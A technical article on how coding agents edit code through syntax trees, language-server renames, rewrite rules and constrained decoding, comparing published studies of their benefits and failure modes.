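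These results don't show that structured reading accounts for the whole gain. Without `readCode`, both models did worse than with text tools alone, so something besides the missing tool must have hurt them. Kim and colleagues suggest that the agent's prompts and planning still assumed structured navigation. Structured reading on its own raised GPT-5-mini's score by only 0.2 points over plain text. Most of that model's cost savings seem to come from structured editing, since removing `editCode` brought its cost close to that of text tools, while removing `readCode` left it close to that of the full system. The cost pattern was reversed for Qwen3-32B.

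CodeStruct's ablation shows at most that finding code by name and changing it by name work best together, and that weak models depend heavily on finding code by name. It doesn't measure the effect of the syntax check separately, because each variant removes a whole tool. The results therefore support using selectors to find code and specify changes, but they don't show that refusing malformed edits makes an agent solve more tasks.

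Amazon also reports savings from node-based editing in Kiro. Its February 2026 post *Surgical precision with AST-based code editing in Kiro* compares Kiro's node engine with its older text tools on PolyBench50, a subset of the SWE-PolyBench benchmark. Model calls per task fell from 40.9 to 26.9, input tokens by 20% and output tokens by 30%. The post doesn't give the share of tasks solved, and an agent can also save calls by giving up early. In a demonstration with one feature request, run once with each version, the time fell from 9 minutes 20 seconds to 4 minutes 44. The four authors listed for the post all worked on CodeStruct, so this isn't an independent replication.

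### Keeping comments and layout

A tool that edits a tree has to turn the result back into a file, and the tree from Python's *ast* library has no comments or spacing. Its `unparse()` function can print code from such a tree, but the original `load_invoice` would come out like this:

```python
def load_invoice(db, user, invoice_id):
    row = db.execute('SELECT owner, total FROM invoices WHERE id = ?', (invoice_id,)).fetchone()
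    if row is None or row[0] != user.id:
        raise PermissionError(invoice_id)
    return row[1]
```

The program behaves as before, but the four-line query is now one line with different quotation marks, and any comments would be lost. A reviewer would have to find the one intended change among dozens of accidental ones.

One remedy is to use the tree only to locate the edit. CodeStruct relies on tree-sitter, a parsing library whose trees give the start and end of each node in the file. A tool can replace the text between these two positions and leave every other byte unchanged, but it needs the original file as well as the tree.

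A lossless syntax tree contains the whole file. Freudenthaler and Göschka (2026), in *A Stable Lossless Syntax Tree for Real-Time Collaborative Programming*, give each node two extra fields, `lead` and `trail`, for the characters that the grammar ignores. Suppose the invoice file had a comment above the check:

```python
    ).fetchone()
    # row[0] is the owner
    if row is None or row[0] != user.id:
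```

The `lead` field of the `if` statement then holds the line break after `fetchone()`, the comment, and the spaces before `if`. The space in front of `!=` goes into the `lead` of that operator. Characters left over after a node's last child go into the node's `trail`. The leaves of the tree, such as `row` and `0`, store their own text. To print the file, the program walks through the tree in order and, for each node, writes the `lead`, then the text or the children, then the `trail`. If b is the content of the file, the requirement is

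print(buildLST(b)) = b

which means that building the tree and printing it gives back the same file, byte for byte.

Freudenthaler and Göschka designed their editor for several people who edit one program at the same time. Existing tools for this send every keystroke to the other participants, who then see broken code whenever somebody is halfway through a line. This editor parses the text after each change and sends nothing while the tree contains an error. Once the text parses, the editor compares the old and new trees and sends a list of operations, which the other participants' copies replay. The four possible operations are to insert a subtree, delete one, move one, or update the text, `lead` or `trail` of a node. As in CodeStruct, people write free text and a parser checks it afterwards, but this editor holds back a malformed change until its author has finished it, whereas CodeStruct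 rejects it.

The system gives every node an identifier that survives later edits elsewhere, and uses it to record which node an operation applies to. Under its rules, it would record the administrator change as deleting the comparison `row[0] != user.id` and inserting the bracketed expression in its place, whatever the line numbers were. A new line near the top of a class shifts the position of everything below it, and a simple comparison records each shifted member as a move. In one large Java file, pasting a single line produced 204 operations this way. The system instead finds the largest set of members that are still in the same order and records moves only for the others, which reduced the list to two operations.

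Freudenthaler and Göschka prove that replaying the list gives the new tree in a standard form, with separators such as commas normalised. The proof therefore allows the replayed file to differ from the intended one in its separators. In their tests, which covered three files each in Java and JavaScript and five kinds of edit, the two matched byte for byte every time. Small and medium files took well under a second. The large JavaScript file took almost three, which is slow for a person typing but matters less when a typical model call takes 4 to 12 seconds, as Kim and colleagues measured. The prototype simulated the second participant on the same machine, and nobody has yet tested the method with coding agents.

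### Broken files and forgiving parsers

Step 5 of `editCode` checks the whole changed tree. If `delete_invoice` already contained a stray bracket, the tool would refuse even a correct replacement for `load_invoice`, because the file would still have an error in it. The agent would first have to repair the bracket with a text edit or the shell. Kim and colleagues expect this to be rare because nearly all committed code parses. Their reasoning applies less well to the files an agent has open, which its own shell commands may have just broken.

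A subtler problem is that a parser built for editors doesn't stop at an error. Tree-sitter's *Introduction* lists useful results despite syntax errors among the library's aims, because an editor has to colour and indent code while somebody is typing it. Tree-sitter therefore always returns a tree. It puts text that it can't fit in under a node marked ERROR, and where one missing token would repair the code, it may add that token. If the model omits the colon after the ownership check, the tree may still contain a zero-width colon marked MISSING.

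According to Tree-sitter's *Query Syntax*, a search for ERROR nodes does not find MISSING nodes. A harness that searches only for ERROR can therefore accept a file that Python cannot run. Checking for both is safer. The function `node_has_error()`, described in *node-metadata*, part of the documentation for an R package for tree-sitter, returns true if a node is an ERROR or has an ERROR or MISSING node anywhere below it. Freudenthaler and Göschka's gate also checks for both.

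The grammar can also be more permissive than the language. Tree-sitter's grammar for Python accepts `print "paid"`, which is valid in Python 2 but a syntax error in Python 3. To check that a particular version of Python will accept the file, a harness has to run that version's parser.

### Other languages and other files

Many files contain more than one language. An HTML parser treats everything inside a `<script>` element as raw text, and GNU Emacs' *Multiple Languages* explains how an editor runs a second parser on that text to get a syntax tree for the JavaScript. Templates that mix HTML with Ruby or JavaScript also need a second parser, and Tree-sitter lets a program restrict a parser to chosen parts of a file. Without the second parser, a syntax check on a web page misses syntax errors in its scripts.

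The invoice file has this problem too. Its SQL commands are strings, and Python's parser doesn't check the contents of strings. If the model writes `SELCT owner, total`, the edit passes the check, and the error appears only when somebody opens an invoice and the database rejects the command.

CodeStruct also builds a separate tree for each file. Suppose the application has a second file, `views.py`, that begins like this:

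```python
from invoices import load_invoice
```

The model removes `load_invoice` from `invoices.py` because it judges the function no longer necessary. The file still parses, so the tool reports success. The unchanged `views.py` also parses, but it fails at its first line when Python runs it. Text tools don't catch this mistake either, as Kim and colleagues point out, but selectors make it easier to commit because the model can delete a function by name without reading or quoting it.

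Covering several files would require an index of which code uses which names, and the harness would have to update it after every edit. Parsing one file takes little time by comparison. A typical `editCode` call took about 0.2 seconds, and all tree operations together took less than 0.8% of the running time with GPT-5.

*Beyond Text Editing* (Pulo, 2026) proposes operations that apply to the whole codebase. The model specifies a change once, and the tool finds every place it affects. In a first trial, agents completed a change across several files more often with these operations than with text tools, and used between a tenth and a hundredth of the tokens. Pulo calls the trial a feasibility probe. It tested only one kind of change, so it can't show how widely the approach works.

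## Renames and rule-based rewrites that aim to preserve behaviour

A model that edits by selector still writes the new code itself, but some changes don't require this. Suppose the user wants `load_invoice` renamed to `load_total` because it returns only the total. A program can compute the new text for every file at once from the two names. Programmers call a change that alters the code but not what it does a refactoring. Code editors have long had refactoring tools, and some harnesses now offer them to models.

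### Renaming a function through a language server

Suppose the application also has these four files:

```python
# views.py
from invoices import load_invoice

def show_total(request):
    total = load_invoice(request.db, request.user, request.args["id"])
    return f"Total: {total}"

# scans.py
def load_invoice(path):
    return open(path, "rb").read()

# monitor.py
TIMED = ["invoices.load_invoice"]

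# routes.py
ROUTES = {"/api/load_invoice": "views.show_total"}
```

The function in `scans.py` reads a scanned document and only happens to have the same name. `monitor.py` lists functions whose running time the application measures, and the application looks them up by name when it starts. `routes.py` contains a web address that customers' programs call.

Find-and-replace changes all six occurrences of `load_invoice`, including the one in `invoices.py`. Two of these changes are wrong. One renames the unrelated function in `scans.py`, and the other changes the web address, which breaks the customers' programs.

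A language server is a program that analyses a project and handles an editor's requests through a standard protocol. It processes a rename in four steps.

1. It resolves the binding, which means that it works out which definition the name at a given position refers to. Here that is the function in `invoices.py`.
2. It finds all references to that definition. The import and the call in `views.py` count, but the function in `scans.py` doesn't.
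3. It checks the new name. The protocol requires an error if the name is not valid, according to ls-types, a library of the protocol's data types, but this rule doesn't define "valid".
4. It returns a list of replacements for all files, called a workspace edit, which the editor or harness applies. The list can also include renamed files, as in the source code of the Go language server.

Step 3 matters even in this small example. If the user had chosen the name `total`, the call in `views.py` would become:

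```python
    total = total(request.db, request.user, request.args["id"])
```

Python treats any name that a function assigns to as local to that function, so the line would try to call a variable that has no value yet. The file would still parse, but the page would crash.

With the name `load_total`, the server correctly makes three replacements and leaves `scans.py` and the web address unchanged. But it also leaves the string in `monitor.py` unchanged, so the application fails when it starts. Find-and-replace would have correctly changed that string. The string in `monitor.py` has to change and the web address must not, because the application uses them differently.

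Kiro's *Refactoring made right*, published in February 2026, describes a tool that gives the model the rename command that programmers run by pressing F2. In its example, a function has eight references and three imports across four files. An agent with text tools needed several calls and still missed some of the references and imports, while the rename tool changed them all in one call. A second tool moves files and updates the imports. For Python, Go and Java, the rename tool relies on whichever language extensions the user has installed, so its quality varies between machines. Kiro gives examples but no success rates.

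Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, had agents rename six helper functions in the Python library requests, each used in two to six files. The agents could look up references but had no rename command, so they made every edit by hand. With text search, they succeeded in every run. With a language server, they succeeded in 67% of runs when it returned only the positions of references, and in 83% when it also returned the surrounding lines. The failures with surrounding lines came from a comment that still contained the old name. Such a comment doesn't affect behaviour, but Xu counted any leftover occurrence as a failure, which favours text search.

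The study also shows how step 2 can fail without an error. One server found only 5 of 15 references to a function. A second server found 14, but it returned only one result until Xu's program had opened all the source files. A harness that renames before the server has finished indexing can therefore miss most of the callers.

Language servers help most when unrelated code uses the same names. In a separate test, agents had to list every call of a function. For one function in the web framework Hono, only 7% of the calls that text search returned were correct. Where names were distinctive, the language server did not improve results. These findings come from a few small repositories, and Xu calls them preliminary.

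### Rewriting code by pattern

A rename changes one name. To change a recurring piece of code, an agent can write a rule. Allain, Blot and colleagues (2026), in *Code Transformation Rule Synthesis using LLMs*, describe the two parts that most rule languages share. A pattern describes the code to find, with metavariables as placeholders for the parts that vary, and a replacement reuses those parts. Here is a rule for ast-grep, a tool that matches patterns against the syntax tree:

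```yaml
id: compare-none-with-is
language: python
rule:
  pattern: $VALUE == None
fix: $VALUE is None
```

The metavariable `$VALUE` stands for any expression. Python programmers generally prefer `is` for this comparison, and linters recommend it. But suppose that the rule matches in two places:

```python
# customers.py
if row == None:
    raise KeyError(customer_id)

# reminders.py
unpaid = session.query(Invoice).filter(Invoice.paid_at == None)
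```

The rule matches only the form of the comparison, so it rewrites both files. The change is harmless in `customers.py` but breaks `reminders.py`, which uses the database library SQLAlchemy. SQLAlchemy redefines `==` so that the comparison produces the SQL condition `paid_at IS NULL`, but a library can't redefine `is`. After the rewrite the condition is false, so the query finds no invoices and no customer gets a reminder.

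Rule languages offer ways to narrow a match. In ast-grep, a rule can require or forbid that the code lies inside some other construct, so it could skip comparisons inside a call to `filter`. It would still match a comparison that the programmer had stored in a variable before passing it to `filter`. *SPELL* (2026) explains that PolyglotPiranha adds explicit scopes and filters, and lets one rule trigger others. For example, a rule that removes the last use of a function can trigger another that removes its import. OpenRewrite rules can be Java programs, and they can check types as well as the code's structure. Comby, by contrast, matches text using only basic information about syntax, so it works with almost any language but can't always distinguish a variable from a function call.

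Models can write such rules. Allain and colleagues gave three models pairs of old and new code and asked for a rule that turns the old code into the new. GPT-5.4's rules almost always ran, and on most of the six datasets their results came closest to the human edits. All three models did better with small local changes than with changes to whole functions or several statements.

A rewrite rule can run without errors and still match more code than intended. crisu83 first let the model in Acolyte write ast-grep patterns directly, which produced edits that were too broad. The model now specifies an operation and a scope, such as "rename `result` to `patternResult` inside `scanFile`", and Acolyte builds the pattern.

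### Previewing a rule before it runs

Because a rule can match hundreds of places, a tool should list the matches before it changes anything. According to the documentation of *ast_edit*, an agent tool built on ast-grep, the first call never writes to disk. It returns each match with its replacement, and the harness then prompts the model to apply or discard the change. If two matches overlap, the run stops. The tool skips files with syntax errors, so a rewrite can be incomplete even when the tool reports success.

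When the model applies a previewed rewrite, the tool runs the rule again on the current files instead of writing the text it showed. It then compares the number of replacements, in total and per file, with the preview. If a colleague has swapped one matching line for another since the preview, the counts agree and the tool changes a line that nobody previewed. If the counts differ, the tool reports an error, but it may already have written the files. Storing a hash of each file at the preview and checking it before writing would prevent both problems. The preview also shows only the first line of each match, up to 120 characters, which could hide the important part of a longer match.

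### When a refactoring preserves behaviour

The conditions under which a refactoring is safe are its preconditions. Renaming a function leaves the program's behaviour unchanged if all of these hold:

- The new name is legal and has no other meaning in any place where the tool writes it.
- The tool changes every reference to the function and nothing else.
- No code looks the function up through a string.
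- The language attaches no special meaning to the old or the new name.
- Every caller is in a file that the tool can change.

`monitor.py` violates the third condition. Looking up parts of a program by name while it runs is called reflection. A tool can't find every case by searching for the old name, because the program may build the name from pieces, as in `"load_" + kind`. The last condition fails for any published library, since other people's projects import its functions. The library's own tests still pass after the rename, but those projects break when they update.

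Python's special method names show why the fourth condition is needed. Python calls a class's `__lt__` method to evaluate `<` for its objects. Oliveira, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Bugs in the Shadows*, renamed such a method to `compare` with Rope, a widely used refactoring library. Rope made the change without reporting a problem, and the program then crashed at the first `<` comparison.

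The researchers attempted 1,152 refactorings of one Python project and found 29 bugs in Rope, some of which also occurred in the editors PyCharm and PyDev. Of these attempts, 480 introduced new type errors. Two thirds of the 480 came from deliberately choosing Python keywords as new names, which Rope should have refused, so the figure is not a failure rate for ordinary use. In response to one name clash, Rope's maintainers said that avoiding it was the user's responsibility.

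A type checker can find many of these errors, but not all. Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi (2026), in *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models*, had a language model examine the diffs of 217 refactorings from the same data and found 13 further bugs, of which the developers accepted 12. One involved a list class whose own `extend` method converted every new element to a special type. When Rope inlined the method, it should have replaced each call with the method's body, but it deleted the definition and left a call in place. That call then used Python's ordinary `extend`, which doesn't convert elements, so the program stored the wrong type of object without raising an error.

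Java's compiler catches more, but refactoring engines for Java have bugs too. In *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026) collected 226 faulty refactorings by Eclipse, IntelliJ IDEA and NetBeans. In 185, the resulting code didn't compile. In the other 41, it compiled but behaved differently from the original. In one of those 41, IntelliJ moved a conditional into a new method and passed `x[0]`, the first element of an array, as an argument. The original code read that element only if a condition was true. Java evaluates arguments before the call, so the new code read it every time and crashed when the array was empty.

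Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Refactoring Engine Bugs*, found that the default options triggered 97.1% of the 518 bugs they studied in the same three programs. Wrong precondition checks caused 62 of the 518, and errors in the transformation itself caused 165. Bug reports can't show how often refactorings go wrong, since nobody reports the successful ones, but they do show that an edit computed by a refactoring tool isn't guaranteed to preserve behaviour.

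Gheyi and colleagues suggest using a language model as an extra check. GPT-5.4 recognised 93.8% of their 226 faulty refactorings, but the test included no correct ones, so the figure doesn't measure false alarms. A model that sees only the diff, like the one in the Python study, can also miss effects on subclasses and callers elsewhere in the code.

### Reviewing and rerunning a rule

If an agent rewrites 400 comparisons one at a time, a reviewer has to read all 400 changes, because any of them could be wrong. If the agent uses a rule, the reviewer can read the rule and then concentrate on the places where it might match something it shouldn't, such as `reminders.py`.

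The reviewer can also check that the commit contains nothing else by running the rule on the earlier commit, using the same version and settings of the tool. The result should exactly match the files in the new commit. Any difference is a change that the rule didn't make, such as an edit to an ownership check that somebody slipped in among the 400 comparisons. The reviewer can't check the same edit this way if a model made it line by line, because the model may write something different the next time.

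The rerun has to start from the old code. One of Allain and colleagues' example rules inserts a conversion into a function call. The result still matches the rule's pattern, so a second run would insert the conversion again. A rename through a language server is harder to replay than a rule, because the references the server finds also depend on its version, the state of its index and the installed libraries. For an exact record, the harness should store the workspace edit along with the request.

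### Changes that no rule can supply

The administrator change to `load_invoice` has to alter behaviour, so no refactoring can make it. A rule could, but its pattern would have to match only one place and its replacement would have to contain the whole new condition. The model would write the same code as in a search-and-replace edit, and the reviewer would have just as much to read. Most feature work is like this, because it adds code that isn't in the project yet. Rules save work when the same change recurs, such as when a library renames a function that hundreds of files call.

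Refactoring still requires someone to decide what to change. In *CodeTaste* (2026), a benchmark of refactorings, agents reached up to 70% alignment with the desired result when the task described the refactoring in detail, but less than 8% when they had to decide for themselves what to improve. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) found that an agent with a general instruction to improve maintainability made mostly cosmetic edits, and variable renames made up 41–57% of its refactorings. When a tool pointed it to specific problems, it made more structural changes, which carried a higher risk of breaking the program.

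*Multi-Agent Coordinated Rename Refactoring* (2026) describes a system in which a developer renames one item and an agent infers the wider intention, such as replacing "Join" with "Query" throughout. The agent then suggests related renames, and the editor's rename command carries out those the developer accepts.

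## Restricting the model's output token by token

When no rule can supply the new code, the model has to write it. Checks such as CodeStruct's syntax check run only after the model has finished, whereas constrained decoding blocks certain mistakes while it is writing. A language model produces text one token at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each position. A checker called a constrainer runs alongside the model and blocks every token that would make it impossible to complete a valid program.

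Suppose the model is rewriting the ownership check in `load_invoice` and has written this much:

```python
    if row is None or (row[0] != user.id and not user.is_admin)
```

Suppose the model gives a line break a probability of 60%, a colon 30% and everything else 10%. If the decoder, the program that picks the tokens, samples the line break, the constrainer rejects it, because an `if` line in Python can't end without a colon. The decoder then sets the probability of the line break to zero and rescales the others to add up to 100%. The colon now has a probability of 75%, and the decoder samples again.

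Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, write this procedure as a loop. In simplified form:

```
program = nothing, or a given beginning such as a function header
repeat:
    p = the model's probabilities for the next token
    repeat:
        t = a token sampled from p
        if t is the end marker and program is valid: return program
        if t is not the end marker and program + t can be completed:
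            leave the inner loop
        p[t] = 0, then rescale p
    program = program + t
```

The model computes its probabilities only once for each accepted token, however many samples the constrainer rejects. The inner loop can't run out of tokens to try, because the vocabulary includes all common single characters, so the decoder can spell out any valid continuation.

### Checking unfinished programs

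Let L be the set of valid programs. The constrainer has to decide whether the unfinished text s belongs to the prefix language of L:

Lᵖ = {s | there is a string s′ such that ss′ ∈ L}

Here ss′ means s followed by s′, which may be empty. The loop starts with text in Lᵖ, accepts only tokens that keep the text in Lᵖ, and returns a program only if it is in L, so any program it returns is valid. But the loop may never end, so real systems stop it after a fixed time or number of tokens.

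An ordinary parser or type checker can't serve as the constrainer because it only checks whether s is already in L, not whether s can still be completed to a string in L. It would reject both the unfinished `if` line above and the same line followed by a line break, but the decoder has to tell the two apart. Grammars have efficient methods for this. Types are harder because the type of an expression can change with every character the model adds.

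### From grammar to types

Syntax errors turn out to be a small part of the problem. Mündler and colleagues had six open models write code in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. Syntax errors made up 6% of the compilation errors and 3.5% of the functional errors, which include every program that failed its tests. Nearly all the other compilation errors were type errors, so the researchers built a constrainer that checks types as well. They explain it with an unfinished function that should report whether a text contains a whole number:

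```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The function `parseInt` needs a string, but `num` is a number. An ordinary type checker would reject `parseInt(num)`, but if the model has only written `parseInt(num` so far, it can still make the line valid by continuing with `.toString())`.

| Continuation | Grammar only | Grammar and types | Reason |
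|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | Blocked | Blocked | The bracket is still open |
| `ber` | Allowed | Blocked | No variable has the name `number` |
| `()` | Allowed | Blocked | A number is not a function |
| `, 10)` | Allowed | Blocked | `parseInt` would receive a number |
| `.toString()` | Allowed | Allowed | Turns the number into a string |

Without constraints, the model CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`, and the program didn't compile. With the type constrainer it wrote `.toString()`.

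The constrainer is an automaton that reads the program character by character and moves from state to state. Each state stores the position in the syntax and the variables declared so far, with their types. After `parseInt(num`, the state records that the text is inside an argument, that the argument must be a string and that `num` is a number. The automaton is a *prefix automaton*, meaning that from every state it can reach, some further text completes the program. The texts it can read without getting stuck are therefore exactly the prefixes of the programs it accepts. To check a token, the decoder feeds it to the automaton and checks whether any state remains.

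Building such an automaton requires knowing whether a number can still become a string. Mündler and colleagues' program checks this by searching a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. From `number`, accessing the member `toString` leads to the type "function that returns a string", and calling that function leads to `string`. Because the search can reach `string` this way, the automaton allows the characters of `.toString`. The search marks the types it has visited so that it doesn't loop.

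Marking alone doesn't guarantee that the search ends, because a function can have a member function that returns it, that member can have its own member function that returns it, and so on without limit. The search therefore skips most types that are more complicated than both the start and the goal. The constrainer is still *sound*, meaning every program it lets through is valid, but it isn't *complete*, because skipping these types makes it block some valid programs.

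With this constrainer, compilation errors fell by more than half when the models wrote functions from a description or translated them from Python. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, produced 17 programs with compilation errors in 636 attempts at HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. None of the 17 had a syntax error, so enforcing a grammar couldn't have prevented them, but the type constrainer reduced the number to two. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by an average of 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, it rose from 79.6% to 81.8%. In a third task, the models were given a program that didn't compile and its error message, and constraints raised the share of successful repairs by 37%.

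Constrained generation took 39% longer on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP, another set of exercises. The decoder rarely has to sample twice, since the first token passed the check in 99.4% of cases even with the smallest model. Earlier decoders check the whole vocabulary at every position, and doing so with this constrainer exceeded the five-minute limit on every task.

Many compilation errors remained because the model didn't finish the program within the token or time limit. In one case, CodeLlama 34B began to call `.sort` on a number. The constrainer blocked that, so the model wrote `.toString` instead and then kept adding calls until it reached the limit.

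### When the constrainer blocks valid code

A later study found that the same constrainer makes models worse. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested it with the same six models and ran each HumanEval exercise ten times per setting. These are the results at temperature 0.1, a setting at which a model nearly always picks its most probable token:

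| Model | Passed tests, unconstrained (%) | Passed tests, constrained (%) | Compiled, unconstrained (%) | Compiled, constrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 35.7 | 32.0 | 91.8 | 90.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.4 | 50.5 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 70.4 | 67.6 | 98.3 | 94.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 82.3 | 72.3 | 98.1 | 90.9 |
| DSCoder-33B | 74.8 | 68.0 | 98.3 | 95.6 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 50.3 | 46.5 | 92.6 | 94.9 |

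Unconstrained decoding passed significantly more tests than constrained decoding in 22 of 24 comparisons across all models, benchmarks and temperatures, and the other two showed no significant difference. Constrained decoding also made compilation worse for several models, although the constrainer is meant to improve it.

Reaching the token or time limit explains at most 3.5 of the ten points that Qwen-2.5-32B lost. Of its constrained attempts, 2.5% reached the token limit and 1.0% the time limit, while its unconstrained attempts almost never reached either. Some attempts crashed the constrainer. The share of programs that compiled but failed the tests also rose, from 15.8% to 18.6%.

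Biagiola and colleagues trace the damage to the constrainer's incompleteness. It doesn't support forward references, in which a program uses a function that it defines further down, though TypeScript allows them and models often write them. In one exercise, Gemma-2-2B's unconstrained solution calls `isPalindrome(i)` in a loop and defines `isPalindrome` below. Under constraints, the model can still write `is`, because the built-in function `isNaN` starts that way, but it can't continue with `Palindrome`. It writes `isNaN` instead, which checks for something unrelated, and adds a helper function that nothing calls. The program type-checks but gives wrong answers. In other attempts, the forced `isNaN` made the model repeat itself endlessly.

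This wasn't a rare case. Of 4,231 programs that Gemma-2-2B had written without constraints and that the TypeScript compiler accepted, the constrainer rejected 982.

Blocking one token at a time also changes the relative odds of the programs that remain. Suppose the model begins the condition with `is` 90% of the time, and otherwise with `String(i)`, the start of a valid comparison that needs no helper function. After `is`, it writes `Palindrome` 99% of the time and `NaN` 1%. If one generated many programs without constraints and discarded those the constrainer rejects, 10% of the original programs would survive with `String(i)` and 0.9% with `isNaN`, so about one survivor in twelve would use `isNaN`. Constrained decoding produces `isNaN` 90% of the time, because it accepts `is` at the usual rate and then blocks `Palindrome`, which leaves `NaN` as the only continuation.

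*AdapTrack* (2025) reports a real case in which constraints raised the probability of a library function from 0.20% to 57.70%. A complete constrainer can also inflate probabilities this way, because the model may give almost no probability to a token's valid continuations.

To measure the distortion, Biagiola and colleagues computed how improbable each program was under the model's own probabilities:

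NLL = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

where n is the number of tokens and a higher value means a less likely program. At temperature 0.1, constrained programs were significantly less likely than unconstrained ones on 22% of the exercises, and more likely on 2%. Programs that timed out were the least likely of all. On exercises that a model solved both ways, the values were practically the same, which fits the explanation that the harm comes from pushing the model away from what it would normally write.

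Type constraints also can't correct a model's misunderstanding of the type system. In an example from *Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (2025), a model avoids a correct program, possibly because it hasn't learned a rule for automatic type conversion. Constrained decoding leads it to another wrong program, one that type-checks.

### Why the two studies disagree

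Both studies used the same constrainer, models and limits of 300 seconds and 1,000 tokens. Temperature doesn't explain their different results either, because at temperature 1.0, constraints raised Qwen's HumanEval score from 79.6% to 81.8% in Mündler and colleagues' study but lowered it from 81.5% to 74.7% in Biagiola and colleagues'.

The likely explanation is that Mündler and colleagues first let the model write each program without constraints, and generated it again with constraints only if the TypeScript compiler rejected it. They did this to imitate a constrainer that supports all of TypeScript. A program with a forward reference to `isPalindrome` compiles, so they kept it unchanged. Biagiola and colleagues constrained every program from the start, so the constrainer's lack of support for some TypeScript features could spoil solutions that were fine without constraints.

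Mündler and colleagues' procedure can't lower the score, because it replaces only programs that don't compile, and those have already failed their tests. The increase shows that some of the constrained second attempts succeeded. A second attempt without constraints would sometimes succeed too, but the study doesn't include that comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the gain in working programs is due to the constraints.

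Their procedure is still the more sensible one. Constraints got 21 of Qwen's failed programs to compile, and 15 of these also passed the tests. But the procedure also requires the ordinary compiler, and the user could instead send the compiler's error message back to the model. The repair results suggest combining the two methods by giving the model the error message and constraining its correction.

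### What a complete constrainer achieves

In one of two attempts to reduce the mismatch between the model and the constrainer, Biagiola and colleagues trained the model further, rewarding it for each program that the constrainer accepted. Qwen-2.5-32B's constrained score on HumanEval rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% that the trained model reached without constraints. The gap between the constrained and unconstrained scores nearly closed for Gemma-2-2B, but only because its unconstrained score fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. The training exercises came from the benchmarks used for the final test, so results on new exercises could be worse.

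The other way was to use a complete constrainer. The researchers couldn't do this for TypeScript, so they switched to TOML, a simple format for configuration files, and constrained only its syntax. They measured how often a model's file exactly matched the reference solution on 100 tasks. They also deliberately made the constrainer incomplete by forbidding some valid text, such as the optional space before an equals sign.

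| Model | Unconstrained (%) | Complete constrainer (%) | No space before `=` (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3 | 48.1 | 28.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5 | 62.5 | 1.9 |

The complete constrainer produced relative improvements of 54% for Gemma and 2.5% for Qwen-2.5-32B. The 80B model gained nothing because it already made almost no syntax errors. But when the constrainer forbade a single space that doesn't affect the file's meaning, the 80B model lost 97% of its correct answers, mostly through timeouts. Forbidding comments did no harm. A designer therefore can't easily guess which gaps in a constrainer will matter.

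These gains are weak evidence of what a complete constrainer for TypeScript's types would achieve, because TOML has far simpler rules and the comparison includes no type checking. Even in TOML, enforcing the syntax doesn't prevent every invalid file. Without constraints, Qwen-2.5-32B wrote 102 invalid files in 1,000 attempts, and 66 of these defined the same key in conflicting ways, which the grammar allows. With the complete TOML constrainer, 6.6% of its files were still invalid.

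### Constraining the meaning of a program

Mündler and colleagues wrote their type constrainer by hand in over 11,000 lines of code, and it has to handle brackets and operator precedence as well as types. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that separates these jobs. The user supplies only a grammar and one or more *pruners*, functions that take a set of syntax trees and remove those that break a rule.

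ChopChop's introductory example asks for a sum of odd numbers with an even total. If the model has written `1+2`, ChopChop handles this in four steps.

1. It lists the ways to read the text. The 2 may be a finished number or the beginning of a longer one.
2. It builds the set of all syntax trees that any continuation could produce. The set is infinite, but ChopChop stores it as a finite structure that refers back to itself, much as the definition "a sum is a number, or a sum plus a number" covers sums of any length.
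3. The pruners remove every tree that contains an even number or has an odd total.
4. ChopChop checks whether any tree is left. If none is, it rejects the text.

Here some trees remain, such as the one for `1+221`, so ChopChop allows the text. If the model's next token is a plus sign, the 2 becomes a complete even number, which leaves no possible trees, so ChopChop blocks the token.

A more useful pruner makes the model preserve behaviour while it rewrites an expression. The user provides rewrite rules, such as `x + y = y + x`. A program applies them repeatedly to the original expression and stores all the equivalent versions in a compact form. The pruner then keeps only trees that match one of these versions. When Nagy and colleagues asked CodeLlama-7B to rewrite `start + (end - start) * scale` with only a grammar as the constraint, it left out the `start +` at the beginning. ChopChop wouldn't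 let the model stop there, because the expression isn't yet equivalent to the original.

In ten rewriting tasks, each run at five temperatures, CodeLlama-13B produced an equivalent program in 13 of 50 attempts without constraints and in 38 with ChopChop. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B went from none to 45. ChopChop's guarantee is similar to a refactoring tool's, and its proof covers exactly the listed rules. But the language in these tests has only arithmetic, function calls and named intermediate results, with no loops or changes to stored data.

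Nagy and colleagues also wrote a pruner for TypeScript's types. No constrainer for this problem can be both sound and complete, and they made the opposite compromise from Mündler and colleagues. Their pruner keeps every well-typed program in the part of TypeScript it covers, along with some ill-typed ones. ChopChop checks the finished program before returning it, so it never returns an ill-typed one, but the model may use up its time limit on a partial program that has no well-typed completion.

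With this pruner, CodeLlama-13B produced code that compiled in 319 of 360 attempts, compared with 259 without constraints. Mündler and colleagues' constrainer reached 347 because it covers more of the language. A grammar without types reached only 236, fewer than with no constraints, probably because it covered so little of TypeScript that it often blocked valid code. Nagy and colleagues counted only whether the TypeScript programs compiled, so their results don't show whether more of them worked.

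Even an ideal constrainer can't prevent a model from making an early decision that is legal but causes problems later. In an example from Nagy and colleagues, a model declares a variable `divisors` as constant and later tries to subtract one from it in a loop. The pruner would block the subtraction, but the declaration is valid TypeScript and stays. They say that models usually don't recover from such a conflict, and at best fill the rest of the program with useless code.

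### What applies to coding agents

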